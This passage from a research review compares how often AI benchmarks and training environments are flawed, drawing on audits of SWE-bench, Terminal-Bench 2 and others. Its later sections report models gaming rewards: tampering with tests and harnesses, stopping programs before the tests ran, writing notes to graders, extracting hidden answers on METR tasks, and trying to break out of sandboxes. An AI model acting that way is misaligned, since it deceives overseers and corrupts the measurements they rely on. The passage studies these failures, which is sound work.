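| Warp | 75.6% (11th) | 79.7% (15th) | 88.3% (4th) |
| Sonar with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.8% (15th) | 80.0% (14th) | 88.0% (7th) |

The top three agents keep their places under both filters. The order below them changes a lot, but only about ten solved tasks separate 5th place from 15th. Warp falls four places if only tasks with major flaws are removed and rises seven if tasks with minor flaws are removed too, so the new ranking depends heavily on how serious a flaw must be to exclude a task.

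The rise in scores is weak evidence that the removed tasks were broken. Removing any group of tasks raises an agent's score if the agent solves a smaller share of them than of the rest. The recalculated percentages fit a benchmark of 464 tasks, which implies that trajectory mode rated 36 tasks as having major flaws. Sonar's agent with Claude Opus 4.5 solved 396 of the 500 tasks and 390 of the 464, so it solved six of the 36. If those 36 tasks had been fair but very hard, and the agent had solved the same six, its score would still have risen to 84.1%.

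An auditor that flags tasks because agents fail them would always produce higher scores. This is a risk in trajectory mode, where the auditor reads the test results and knows whether the agent failed. Wang and colleagues checked for it by counting flagged tasks that the agent had passed. They found a fair number, and on some benchmarks more than in static mode, so the auditor isn't simply copying the results. It could still be more likely to find fault with a task after seeing the agent fail. A better check would be to hide the outcome from the auditor, or to compare the flagged tasks with unflagged ones that people had rated equally difficult, much as OpenAI did in 2024.

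### How often people agreed with the auditor

Wang and colleagues had people review samples of the findings. "Strict" agreement means the reviewer accepted the finding as it stood. The last column also includes findings the reviewer accepted in part.

| Sample | Findings | Strict agreement | At least partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major flaws, static mode, 12 well-known benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
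| Minor flaws, static mode, same benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major flaws, trajectory mode, SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 92% | 96% |

The samples are small. The 73% precision (the share of findings that are correct) is based on 41 of 56 findings, and the true figure could plausibly lie between 60 and 83%. For SWE-bench Verified, the range is about 75 to 98%. The 12 benchmarks include no medical or safety ones, so nobody checked the domains with the highest rates.

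Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports a similar figure with a different method. Its system uses statistics to pick out questions that unusually many models get wrong, then has a language model judge whether each is flawed. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions the system flagged had demonstrable flaws.

Human reviewers can also be wrong. In another Toolathlon task, the agent must fill in sources for a list of AI models and prefer official ones. The auditor objected that for one model the grader accepts only a link to a private user's copy. A reviewer rejected the finding. Wang and colleagues don't explain why, and the objection sounds reasonable as they describe it. Reviewers may also have accepted mistaken findings too easily if they read the auditor's argument before forming their own view. OpenAI tried to prevent this in July by having its engineers judge each task before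 they saw the automatic analysis.

### The Terminal-Bench 2 repair

Measuring how many flaws an auditor misses, which precision doesn't capture, requires a list of real flaws compiled independently of the auditor. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 supplied one when they proposed repairs to 22 of its 89 tasks. Wang and colleagues set aside four tasks whose repairs they considered routine and split the other 18 into 21 issues. In trajectory mode, the auditor had found 14 of the 21, a recall of 66.7%, and partly identified three more.

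The recall depends on which issues are counted. Two of the four excluded repairs gave tasks more memory or limited how much they used, because the tasks could run out of memory and crash, which could make a good agent fail. Counting those two as missed lowers the recall from 14 of 21 to 14 of 23, or 61%. The team notes that the repair did not fix one of the 21 issues, a test that downloads data from GitHub while it runs. Without that issue, the recall would be 13 of 20, or 65%.

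The auditor also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers had not changed. Wang and colleagues reviewed its 11 findings on the seven most serious of these tasks and accepted eight outright. One accepted finding concerns a test that requires a calculation to finish within microseconds. The maintainers' list was therefore also incomplete, and the auditor's recall against all real flaws is unknown.

The auditor's most interesting miss is in `fix-git`, where the agent must find website changes lost in a stray commit and merge them back. The setup files were still in the environment, so an agent could copy the finished versions into place without recovering anything. The maintainers closed this loophole. The auditor presumably missed it because its rubric is mainly about whether a competent developer could pass, and the task is fair to anyone who does the work.

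### Gabor's check of Terminal-Bench 2

Another automated check had caught the `fix-git` loophole by looking for the opposite fault, tests that check too little. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Jonathan P. Gabor gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions, files, reference solution and tests for each Terminal-Bench 2 task and had it rate the test coverage from 1 to 5. The model gave `fix-git` a 2 and 14 other tasks a 3. The benchmark's makers had already put an average of three hours of human review into each task and used an agent to look for ways to cheat.

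In another of the 15 tasks, the agent must write a pattern that recognises IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on a network. The reference solution wrongly accepts some addresses with a leading zero, and the tests include no such addresses.

Gabor read all 15 tasks and judged two of the ratings to be false alarms. In a chess task, the model reported gaps in the tests that didn't exist. In a task about extracting moves from a video, it flagged the tests for requiring only 90% accuracy, although the instructions stated that threshold. Gabor didn't feel qualified to judge three others. He confirmed the remaining ten, or 83% of the 12 he could judge. That figure is based on one person's reading, and Gabor disclosed that he was a fellow at Fulcrum, a company that builds a tool for such audits.

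The video task did have a flaw, but Gabor's prompt wasn't designed to find it. The agent had to fetch the video from YouTube, which is unreliable, and the maintainers fixed this by adding a copy to the environment. A model can flag a faulty task for the wrong reason, so an audit can look more accurate when it counts correctly flagged tasks than when it counts correct findings.

Gabor suggested publishing small corrected versions of benchmarks and rerunning models only on the changed tasks. A benchmark maintainer replied under the post that this is harder than it sounds, and raised the same problems with comparing old and new scores that OSWorld's repairs had caused.

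### BenchGuard

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published a month before Auto Benchmark Audit, presents BenchGuard. BenchGuard is the cheaper of the two because it makes a single request to a language model for each task instead of sending an agent to explore the files. The request contains the task's prompt, reference program, grading script and environment settings, and the model looks for contradictions between them. Checking 50 tasks with five models cost $14.38.

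The audit found 12 flaws in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, that the benchmark's makers confirmed. In one, the prompt names the file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads a different file. In another, the agent must save a list of drugs as SMILES strings, a notation for chemical structures, but the grader searches the list for the drug name "Foscarnet". The makers and nine outside experts had reviewed these tasks more than once.

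Tu and colleagues also tested BenchGuard on 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench. Human experts had revised 17 of them, and those revisions gave a list of 24 issues. Wang and colleagues later ran their own auditor on both sets with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that Tu and colleagues had used.

| Auditor | ScienceAgentBench, 12 issues | BIXBench, 24 issues |
|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 13 |
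| Auto Benchmark Audit with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 15 |
| BenchGuard with five models combined | 11 | 20 |

Using several models helped more than giving one model tools. But the 12 ScienceAgentBench issues came from BenchGuard's own audit, so finding them again gives little information about what BenchGuard misses. The BIXBench list is a better test, although the revisions came from Phylo, a company where four of BenchGuard's six authors work. A language model also matched the findings to the issues. Replacing it with each of two other models reduced the number of matches from 20 to 19 and 17.

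Each extra model also adds false alarms. The five models produced 383 findings for the 50 BIXBench tasks. Tu and colleagues report what share of the findings on revised tasks match an issue on the experts' list (for Claude Opus 4.6, 38.7% match exactly). They warn that this share is not precision, because a finding that matches nothing may be a real flaw that the experts overlooked. In one BIXBench task, for example, the reference program drops two samples that the prompt never mentions. All five models flagged this, but the experts had not, so the finding counts as a mismatch.

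Tu and colleagues therefore reviewed the 272 findings that matched nothing. Only 24 were strong candidates for real flaws, and these involved just five tasks. Most of the others were complaints about scoring that nobody had shown to matter, or objections to defensible scientific choices. The review identified the five probable flaws in less than an hour, but the raw number of findings greatly overstates the number of flaws.

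ScienceAgentBench's makers then fixed the issues BenchGuard had raised and scored some models on the corrected version. Of the five scores Tu and colleagues list, four rose by between 0.3 and 2 percentage points and one fell by 1.9. Repairing tasks is a fairer test than removing them, because the hard tasks stay in the benchmark. The changes are much smaller than the 10-point change Wang and colleagues got by removing tasks. However, most of the models solved fewer than one task in six, so they would often have failed even a repaired task.

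### Correcting the flagged rate for the auditor's mistakes

An auditor with known precision and recall allows a rough estimate of the true share of flawed tasks:

true rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall

Multiplying the share of tasks flagged by the auditor's precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by its recall adds the flawed tasks it missed. With the figures from Auto Benchmark Audit, this gives 25.7% × 0.73 ÷ 0.667, or about 28%. In a set of 1,000 tasks, the auditor would flag 257, of which about 188 would be flawed. If those are two thirds of all the flawed tasks, the total is about 281, including about 94 that the auditor missed.

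The result is close to the original 25.7% only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel, and the inputs don't belong together:

- The flagged rate covers static audits of 168 benchmarks with Claude Opus 4.7. The precision comes from 12 of the best-known ones.
- The recall comes from a single benchmark, in trajectory mode, with the older Claude Opus 4.6. It includes flaws of any severity, while the flagged rate counts only major ones.
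- The flagged rate counts tasks, but the precision and recall count findings or issues, and a task can have several.

Given the small samples alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 47%. The difference between static and trajectory mode matters just as much. If static mode catches only 53% of what trajectory mode does, its recall could be closer to 35% than 67%, and the same formula would then give an estimated true rate of 53%.

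The corrected rate can be far off. On SWE-bench Verified, the auditor flagged 4.2% of tasks. Correcting for the 92% precision that reviewers measured there and a recall of 66.7% gives 5.8%, but OpenAI's engineers had already found faults in 16.4% of the same tasks. To explain the gap, either static mode's recall would have to be about 24%, or the engineers must have counted many flaws that the auditor classifies as minor.

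## How the reported flaw frequencies compare

Auto Benchmark Audit reported major flaws in 4.2% of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, while OpenAI's engineers judged at least 16.4% of them faulty. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimated that 5 to 10% were invalid, and BenchJack passed all 500 without solving any of them. The figures differ mostly because the auditors examined different tasks and counted different faults.

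In the table, "rejection" means false rejection and "acceptance" means false acceptance. In the last column, "at least" means that nobody examined the remaining tasks.

| Audit and benchmark | Tasks examined | What counted as a flaw | Direction | Who judged | Reported rate | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2024, SWE-bench | 1,699 of 2,294, at random | Unclear issue, unfair tests or other major problem, if one of three reviewers objected | Mostly rejection | 93 developers | 68.3% | About 68% |
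| UTBoost, SWE-bench Verified | About 410 with a passing patch | An added test exposes a wrong patch | Acceptance | GPT-4o, then two researchers | 5.2% | At least 5.2% |
| Brand and Denain, SWE-bench Verified | 40 of the 85 that five leading agents all failed | Unclear issue or overly strict tests | Rejection | The researchers | 35% of the 40 | 5–10%, by extrapolation |
| OpenAI, February 2026, SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | Faulty tests or prompt | Rejection | At least six engineers per task, then a second team | 59.4% | At least 16.4% |
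| SWE-ABS, SWE-bench Verified | Tasks that the 30 best agents passed | A passing patch fails stronger tests | Acceptance | Language models, then the researchers | 19.8% of patches | 50% (251 tasks) |
| OpenAI, July 2026, SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731, chosen by a filter | Any of four kinds of fault | Both | Agents with a researcher; five engineers per task | 27.4%; 34.1% | At least the same |
| Zhu and colleagues, τ-bench | All | An agent that does nothing passes | Acceptance | The benchmark's grader | 38% (airline), 6% (retail) | The same, for each part |
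| Zhu and colleagues, OSWorld | 46 Chrome tasks | A changed website broke the grader | Rejection | The researchers | 28% | At least 3.6% |
| BenchJack, ten benchmarks | All | A script passes without doing the work | Acceptance | Each benchmark's grader | 33–100% | The same |
| Auto Benchmark Audit, 168 benchmarks | 34,285, task files only | Major mismatch between prompt and grading | Both, mainly rejection | Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.7% | 4.2% of SWE-bench Verified, 11.6% of SWE-Bench Pro |
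| Gabor, Terminal-Bench 2 | All 89 | Tests check too little | Acceptance | Claude Opus 4.5, then Gabor | 15 tasks flagged | At least 11% (10 confirmed) |

Of the human reviews, only OpenAI's 2024 campaign drew its tasks at random, so only its reported rate applies to the whole benchmark.

The share of patches affected by a flaw can differ greatly from the share of tasks affected. The tests in SWE-ABS rejected a fifth of the previously passing patches, but those patches came from half of the benchmark's tasks. METR estimates that maintainers would not merge about half of the passing patches, but this is also a share of patches, so it does not belong in the table.

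### The same 500 tasks

Aggarwal and Hu also cite a study called PAIChecker, which found that the pull request does not match the issue in 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The reported figures compare as follows.

| Tasks out of 500 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 16 (3.2%) | Tasks that do not run reliably on Epoch AI's computers |
| 21 (4.2%) | Major flaws that Auto Benchmark Audit found in the task files |
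| 26 (5.2%) | Tasks where UTBoost's added tests exposed a wrong patch |
| 36 (7.2%) | Major flaws that Auto Benchmark Audit found when it also read an agent's attempt |
| 25–50 (5–10%) | Brand and Denain's estimate of invalid tasks |
| 68 (13.6%) | Tasks whose pull request and issue do not match |
| At least 82 (16.4%) | Tasks that OpenAI's engineers judged faulty |
| About 100 (20%) | Major and minor flaws that Auto Benchmark Audit found when it also read an agent's attempt |
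| 115 (23%) | Tasks whose tests two language models considered too strict |
| 251 (50%) | Tasks where a passing patch failed the stronger tests of SWE-ABS |
| 500 (100%) | Tasks that BenchJack's script passed |

The counts of 36 tasks with major flaws and 100 with major or minor flaws are inferred from the scores that Wang and colleagues recalculated after removing flagged tasks. Those scores fit a benchmark with 464 tasks left after removing the major flaws, and about 400 after also removing the minor ones.

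Nearly all of these figures can be right, because a task may be sound by one standard and faulty by another. In the pylint task, the tests crash on any fix that lacks a function called `get_annotation`. OpenAI's engineers and Auto Benchmark Audit both counted this task as faulty, but a search for wrong patches that pass the tests would probably miss it, since hardly any patch passes. In the Django task about session data, a patch that broke the older format passed the benchmark's tests. An auditor looking for weak tests would count this task as faulty, but one who starts from the tasks models fail may never see it. BenchJack counts both tasks, because its script changes the reported test results regardless of what the tests check.

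OpenAI found 82 tasks that reject correct work, and UTBoost found 26 that accept wrong work. Some tasks may be on both lists, so the combined total is between 82 and 108 tasks, or 16 to 22% of the benchmark.

UTBoost and SWE-ABS disagree more seriously. Both looked for tasks whose tests are too weak, and UTBoost found 26 while SWE-ABS found 251. This is partly because SWE-ABS used a newer model and more agents' patches. But UTBoost counted a task only after two researchers had agreed that the original tests were inadequate, whereas SWE-ABS mostly treated any departure from the reference solution as an error. SWE-ABS's researchers found that the new tests for 53 of its tasks were too closely fitted to the reference solution, but excluding those still leaves at least 198. The true number is probably between UTBoost's count and SWE-ABS's.

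### How Epoch AI reached 5 to 10%

Brand and Denain published their estimate in June 2025, eight months before OpenAI's audit. They reached it in four steps:

1. They took the five best submissions on the SWE-bench leaderboard and found 85 tasks (17%) that none of them had solved.
2. They read 40 of these tasks, looking for unclear issues and overly strict tests, and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid.
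3. They applied the 35% to all the unsolved tasks, which gives about 6% of the benchmark.
4. They applied it also to the tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved, which raises the estimate to 10%.

The auditors say they were deliberately strict because they wanted an upper bound on the rate of invalid tasks. For example, they counted one task as invalid because its issue mentions a failure with negative hours, while the tests also check negative minutes. Many programmers would have handled both without being asked. The auditors write that a looser standard would bring the rate closer to 5%.

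The 10% is still not an upper bound for the whole benchmark, because the calculation assumes that no task solved by three or more of the five submissions is invalid. It also leaves out weak tests, which Brand and Denain mention only as a reason why scores might be too high. Their reasons for confidence were that maintainers had merged every fix and three annotators had reviewed every task. But the pylint fix was merged too, and a merge only shows that the maintainers accepted that fix.

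The fourth step allows a rough comparison with OpenAI's review. If 35% of a group of tasks equals 10% of the benchmark, the group has about 143 tasks, close to the 138 that OpenAI's engineers reviewed. The two groups may contain different tasks, but each is roughly the hardest quarter of the benchmark. The gap between 10% and 16.4% therefore comes almost entirely from the share judged faulty, which was 35% in the sample of 40 and 59% in OpenAI's review. Even with so small a sample, chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that wide. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each task, and a larger group has more chances to notice that a test depends on a name nobody could guess.

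Epoch AI's SWE-bench page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The page gives no reason and still cites the 5 to 10% estimate, so the label does not seem to reflect a new count. Possible reasons include OpenAI's audit and contamination, a risk that Brand and Denain had already rated as high in 2025.

Rising scores were enough to change the verdict, even without a higher error rate. Brand and Denain mention a score of 70.2% for Claude 3.7, which means it failed 149 tasks. If 50 tasks were invalid, they could explain at most about a third of those failures. A model that scores 95% fails only 25 tasks, and even the low estimate of invalid tasks could account for all of them.

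The 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out have a different problem. Some need network access, and others conflict with the versions of the software they depend on. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later got all 500 to work. Agents on another leaderboard had solved 11 of Epoch AI's 16 in at least one run, so whether a task works may depend on the computer it runs on.

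### What moves a rate most

Counting a shared fault against every task it affects has the largest effect, because it can raise any benchmark's flaw rate to 100%. BenchJack's flaws mostly affect either one task or all of them, and its headline rates come from the flaws that affect all tasks. UTBoost found inadequate tests in 26 tasks, a rate of 5.2%, but the mistake in the program that reads test logs affected 271. Counting that mistake as a flaw in each of those tasks would have raised the rate to at least 54%, although correcting it exposed only 79 wrong patches.

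Among audits that judge tasks one at a time, the reported rate depends most on which tasks were selected for review. OpenAI's 59.4% of audited tasks is 16.4% of all 500 tasks, and OSWorld's 28% is 3.6% of the full benchmark. In the July audit, the engineers called 87% of the tasks they reviewed broken, which is 34% of SWE-Bench Pro. In each case the smaller figure is a minimum for the whole benchmark. The larger figure covers only tasks already suspected of being flawed or, for OSWorld, the part most exposed to changing websites.

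Auto Benchmark Audit's rates rise by a factor of about 2.7 on both SWE-bench sets when minor flaws are counted, from 4.2% to 11.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 11.6% to 31.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. The 31.1% is close to OpenAI's estimate of 30%, which suggests that OpenAI's "broken" label covers much of what the auditor called minor, but this is only a guess until someone compares the two lists task by task.

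Flaw frequencies based on a numerical score also depend on an arbitrary cutoff. For *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark of test writing, a language model scored each task's official tests from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept tasks whose tests scored at least 80. This removed 270 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks (37%), 22 of 300 from SWE-bench Multilingual (7%) and 3 of 113 from DeepSWE (3%).

The rule for combining reviewers' judgments can matter as much as the threshold. In OpenAI's 2024 labels, all three annotators faulted the tests in 19% of tasks, and at least one did in 61%. The rule mattered much less in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), which audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a public set of training tasks taken from GitHub. Two model families, Claude and GPT, each compared the tests with the issue. If a test seemed to require something the issue never stated,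 an agent ran it on an alternative fix in the task's container. Where the families disagreed or were unsure, they reviewed each other's fixes and debated. In 963 tasks (42.5%), both families concluded that the tests wrongly rejected correct work, and in 1,091 (48.2%), at least one did.

Requiring a concrete fix that fails the tests probably explains much of this agreement, since it leaves less room for vague impressions. Running the tests proves that the alternative fix fails them, but the models still have to judge whether that fix meets the issue's requirements.

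Whether an auditor finds a flawed task depends on whether its grader is too strict or too lenient. OpenAI's audits found mostly tests that reject correct work. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for writing graders, includes an audit that found mostly graders that accept incorrect work. In one set of 82 tasks, it confirmed faults in 27 by execution. Of the 158 findings that passed its checks, 91 were faults that made the grader too lenient and 29 were faults that made it too strict.

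The difference in method explains part of the contrast. *Veritas* gave graders incomplete or slightly wrong work to see whether it passed. In DeepSWE, 36 of 106 tasks (34%) gave full marks to the reference solution with one block of changes removed. *SWEPatchTest* had a model read and score DeepSWE's tests, and only 3% fell below the cut-off. The 34% may be too high if some of the removed blocks were unnecessary for a correct fix, but reading tests is evidently a poor way to find out what faulty work they accept.

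*Veritas* is also relevant to the question the 2025 checklist left open about τ²-bench. In 24 of the 146 tasks it audited, an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. The benchmark also checks for expected actions, so such an agent would not necessarily get full marks. In another 33 tasks, the grader rejects an agent that does nothing but accepts an attempt that is close but wrong.

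Some faults do not consistently raise or lower scores. In MCP-Atlas, a benchmark graded by a language model, the grader gave different verdicts on identical answers in 72 of 500 tasks. The rate of flawed tasks can also change without anyone editing the benchmark. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which audited 28 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, has a separate category for tasks altered after release by changes in package versions, websites or public services. Its workflow needs an extra verification stage partly because auditing alone did not reliably catch these changes.

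### Which rates can be compared

Comparisons are safest between benchmarks that one auditor checked with the same rules. Auto Benchmark Audit found major flaws in SWE-Bench Pro at almost three times the rate in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI also found a higher rate of faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Excluding tasks whose main fault is low-coverage tests, its two reviews of that benchmark found about 170 to 180 faulty tasks, or 23 to 25%, compared with 16.4% for SWE-bench Verified. Both percentages are minimums and OpenAI chose the tasks differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but SWE-Bench Pro very likely has the larger share of unfair tasks.

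SWE-Gym and the original SWE-bench can also reasonably be compared. Both consist of GitHub tasks that nobody had filtered by hand for fairness, and both audits checked whether the tests reject correct work. The rate was 43 to 48% for SWE-Gym and about 38% for SWE-bench, counting only tasks that a majority of the three annotators flagged. Two different methods thus suggest that roughly two in five unfiltered tasks of this type have tests that can reject a correct fix. Most such tests still accept some correct fixes, so this doesn't mean that two in five correct fixes are rejected.

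For SWE-Bench Pro, there are now at least six counts of problem tasks among the same 731:

- Auto Benchmark Audit rated 85 tasks (12%) as having a major flaw.
- Aggarwal and Hu describe a corrected set, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, whose makers collected 119 publicly reported problem tasks (16%) and revised 102, of which 75 had overly narrow tests.
- OpenAI's agents and researcher called 200 broken (27%).
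- *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the paper on the benchmark's new version, also reports 200 flagged tasks.
- OpenAI's engineers called 249 broken (34%).
- The makers of V2 ended up repairing or removing 480 tasks (66%).

Nobody has published how many tasks the two sets of 200 share, so the matching counts may be a coincidence. The V2 audits also covered instructions that make a task too easy by copying details of the tests or solution, a fault that OpenAI's categories leave out. The 66% figure is the share of tasks that were changed, including 280 that the audits had not flagged. It therefore measures how thorough the repair was and isn't evidence that two thirds of the old tasks gave wrong scores.

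Exploitability rates and invalid-task rates cannot substitute for each other, and even two exploitability rates aren't always comparable. BenchJack's 100% on Terminal-Bench reflects what the grader allows, while Zhong and colleagues' 16% on command-line tasks is closer to what a model might do during an ordinary run.

### A misquoted rate

The BenchJack paper's introduction cites OpenAI's February audit as evidence that benchmark scores are becoming unreliable. Wang and colleagues write that OpenAI found that most tasks in a "sampled subset" had tests that "could pass with incorrect solutions". But OpenAI had reported that the tests "reject functionally correct submissions".

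The misquotation reverses the direction of the error. Wang and colleagues list the figure among reward hacking incidents, but overly strict tests reject correct patches and don't help a model cheat. A reader who believed their version might try to fix SWE-bench Verified by adding stricter tests, which could make even more correct patches fail.

The word "sampled" also suggests that the 138 tasks were typical, but OpenAI picked them because o3 kept failing them. The mistake is hard to spot because SWE-ABS, a different study with a much looser standard of proof, later reported possible false acceptances in half of the benchmark's tasks. Readers could take that result as support for the BenchJack version.

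The Auto Benchmark Audit paper contains a smaller mistake of this kind. Wang and colleagues write that an earlier study, *SWE-Bench+*, found "32.7% solution leakage" in SWE-bench, but that figure is a share of the 251 passing patches from one agent. It comes to 82 patches, so the study found leaks in under 4% of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks, though it checked only tasks that the agent had passed. Wang and colleagues also attribute an "order-of-magnitude inflation" to weak tests. But the agent's corrected score was about a third of the original, and leaked solutions accounted for roughly half of the drop.

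It is debatable whether those leaks are flaws. Brand and Denain point out that users of open-source projects often suggest a fix when they report a bug, and that many projects ask them to. They regard such suggestions as part of real bug reports, so they exclude them from their estimate of 5 to 10%.

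## Flaws reported in developers' private training environments

Developers rarely publish their training environments, so most evidence of flaws in them comes from the companies themselves. Only Anthropic seems to have published the share of its training environments that it found faulty, which it gave as "over 10%" without a total or a breakdown.

### Anthropic's 10%

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) describes flaws in the company's own reinforcement learning environments. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. An automated system reviewed every environment, but people had to rule on each one it flagged, and they fell behind. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than a tenth of the environments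 it was using in production. Some were open to reward hacking, while others had broken tasks or were set up wrongly. Anthropic put them back into use only once it had repaired them.

This figure is a share of environments, which can be very different from a share of tasks. According to Barber and Denain, a simulated office program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one. Suppose a company has 90 coding environments with one task each and ten office programs with 200 tasks each. Ten faulty environments would be 10% of the total in either case, but they would contain only 0.5% of the tasks if they were coding environments and 96% if they were office programs.

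The true share of flawed environments was probably higher than the share Anthropic flagged, because its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and, as the company acknowledges, some flawed environments escape detection. The environments had also been through earlier filtering, so the share among newly built ones may have been higher still. However, the count includes both exploitable and misconfigured environments, and some of those faults may have been minor.

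Anthropic has an interest in how readers interpret its report that a tenth of its environments had faults. It wrote the post after its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and it says its quality control may have prevented worse incidents. Still, a company gains little by admitting such faults, so the figure is believable as a minimum.

### Faults that developers found during training

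In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. It wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned one. Anthropic thinks the habit spread from environments whose prompts did include a reviewer. The model also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

A fault in shared training code can affect far more of a model's training than one bad task. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an outside critique by Redwood Research, discusses an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic took a long time to notice it. Developers try to avoid this because a model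 rewarded for its reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. The 8% is a share of chains of thought, so it isn't comparable with the 10% of environments.

OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that a model in training had exploited flaws in its coding environments' graders, for example by ending a program before the tests had run.

To see how such flaws affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments that a model had already hacked in a real training run or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems more than Anthropic's released models did. Anthropic had run a related experiment in November 2025, using production coding environments it knew to be vulnerable. Because the researchers chose these environments for their flaws, the experiments show that Anthropic had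 at least 80 hackable environments at some point, but not what share of its environments were hackable.

Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments had contributed to its models' break-ins. In a later assessment, it could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning that led Claude Mythos 5 to conclude that the real internet was a simulation. Similar reasoning appeared in training runs but did not become more common as they went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. This weakens Anthropic's suspicion, at least for that part of the model's behaviour.

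*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, reports how often a model tried shortcuts while training on coding tasks made from GitHub pull requests. The team first removed later commits from the repositories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. It then ran an automated review of the attempts by one of its models, Qwen-Turbo.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
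|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing the patch to suit the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation harness | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

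Most of these behaviours were associated with a lower pass rate. The clearest exception was retrieving a solution, which was associated with a pass rate 12 points higher. The Qwen Team takes the lower pass rates as a sign that its precautions were working. But a model may be more likely to try shortcuts when it is stuck, in which case the pass rate would be low even if the shortcuts sometimes helped.

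These figures show how often the behaviour occurred, so they don't show how many tasks were exploitable. The same is true of the team's results on three versions of SWE-bench, where quality filtering and monitoring during training reduced the rate of hacked passes from 28.6% to 0.6% and raised the rate of clean passes from 40.2% to 60.5%. If both rates are shares of all attempts, about two in five passes involved hacking before these measures.

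The Qwen Team also built a judge that checks each training task for unclear instructions and for tests that don't match the instructions. The team charts the share of tasks judged good but does not discuss the number. On tasks labelled by people, the judge's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was above 90% for recognising clear instructions but between 75 and 81% for deciding whether the tests matched them, so even an exact share would have been uncertain.

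### What suppliers and buyers report

AI companies buy many of their environments from outside suppliers. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups, large AI companies, and newer, smaller AI companies. The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve. Another founder called maintaining quality while scaling up the main bottleneck. A researcher at one of the smaller AI companies worried that contractors were having language models do their work.

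Training environments often contain copies of well-known websites for a model to practise on. One researcher complained that suppliers generate buggy copies with AI, leaving "a large amount of useless bad environments".

Buyers have a financial reason to check the tasks they buy. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, while Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that training on one task uses about $2,400 of computing. A faulty $200 task could therefore waste twelve times its price in computing. One check mentioned in the interviews is to have a second person solve the task without seeing the answer, which shows that the task is possible but not whether a model could cheat.

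Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes flawed environments from the buyer's side in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*. One is a simulated sales database that returns out-of-date records under load, so a model that acts sensibly on them loses reward. Another is a customer-support environment that rewards the model for marking a ticket "resolved", whether or not it has helped the customer. Some environments also fail to reset fully, so what one attempt leaves behind can raise or lower the reward for a later one.

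As a rule of thumb, she recommends that developers fix the harness before blaming the model if an environment fails more than 5% of the time. The 5% is not a measured failure rate, and it seems to refer to runs that break rather than tasks with unfair tests.

Suppliers and buyers of training environments both have commercial interests in what they say about quality. Suppliers benefit if buyers believe that good environments are hard to make, because this justifies higher prices and makes cheaper competitors look risky. Invisible Technologies, which sells training data, warns on its blog that models will exploit any gap between a grader and the real standard, which may well be true but also promotes its business. Buyers benefit from complaining because complaints put pressure on suppliers. Both groups describe the same problems despite their opposing interests, which is decent evidence that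 the problems are common.

None of these sources gives a rejection rate, the share of delivered tasks or environments that a buyer sends back. Such a rate would be useful but would cover only the faults that the buyer's checks catch. Barber and Denain's interviewees are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how much any of them has seen.

### Cheating on METR's private tasks

Private test suites can also be exploited. METR uses mostly unpublished tasks to measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested with the same agent program.

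METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

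| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
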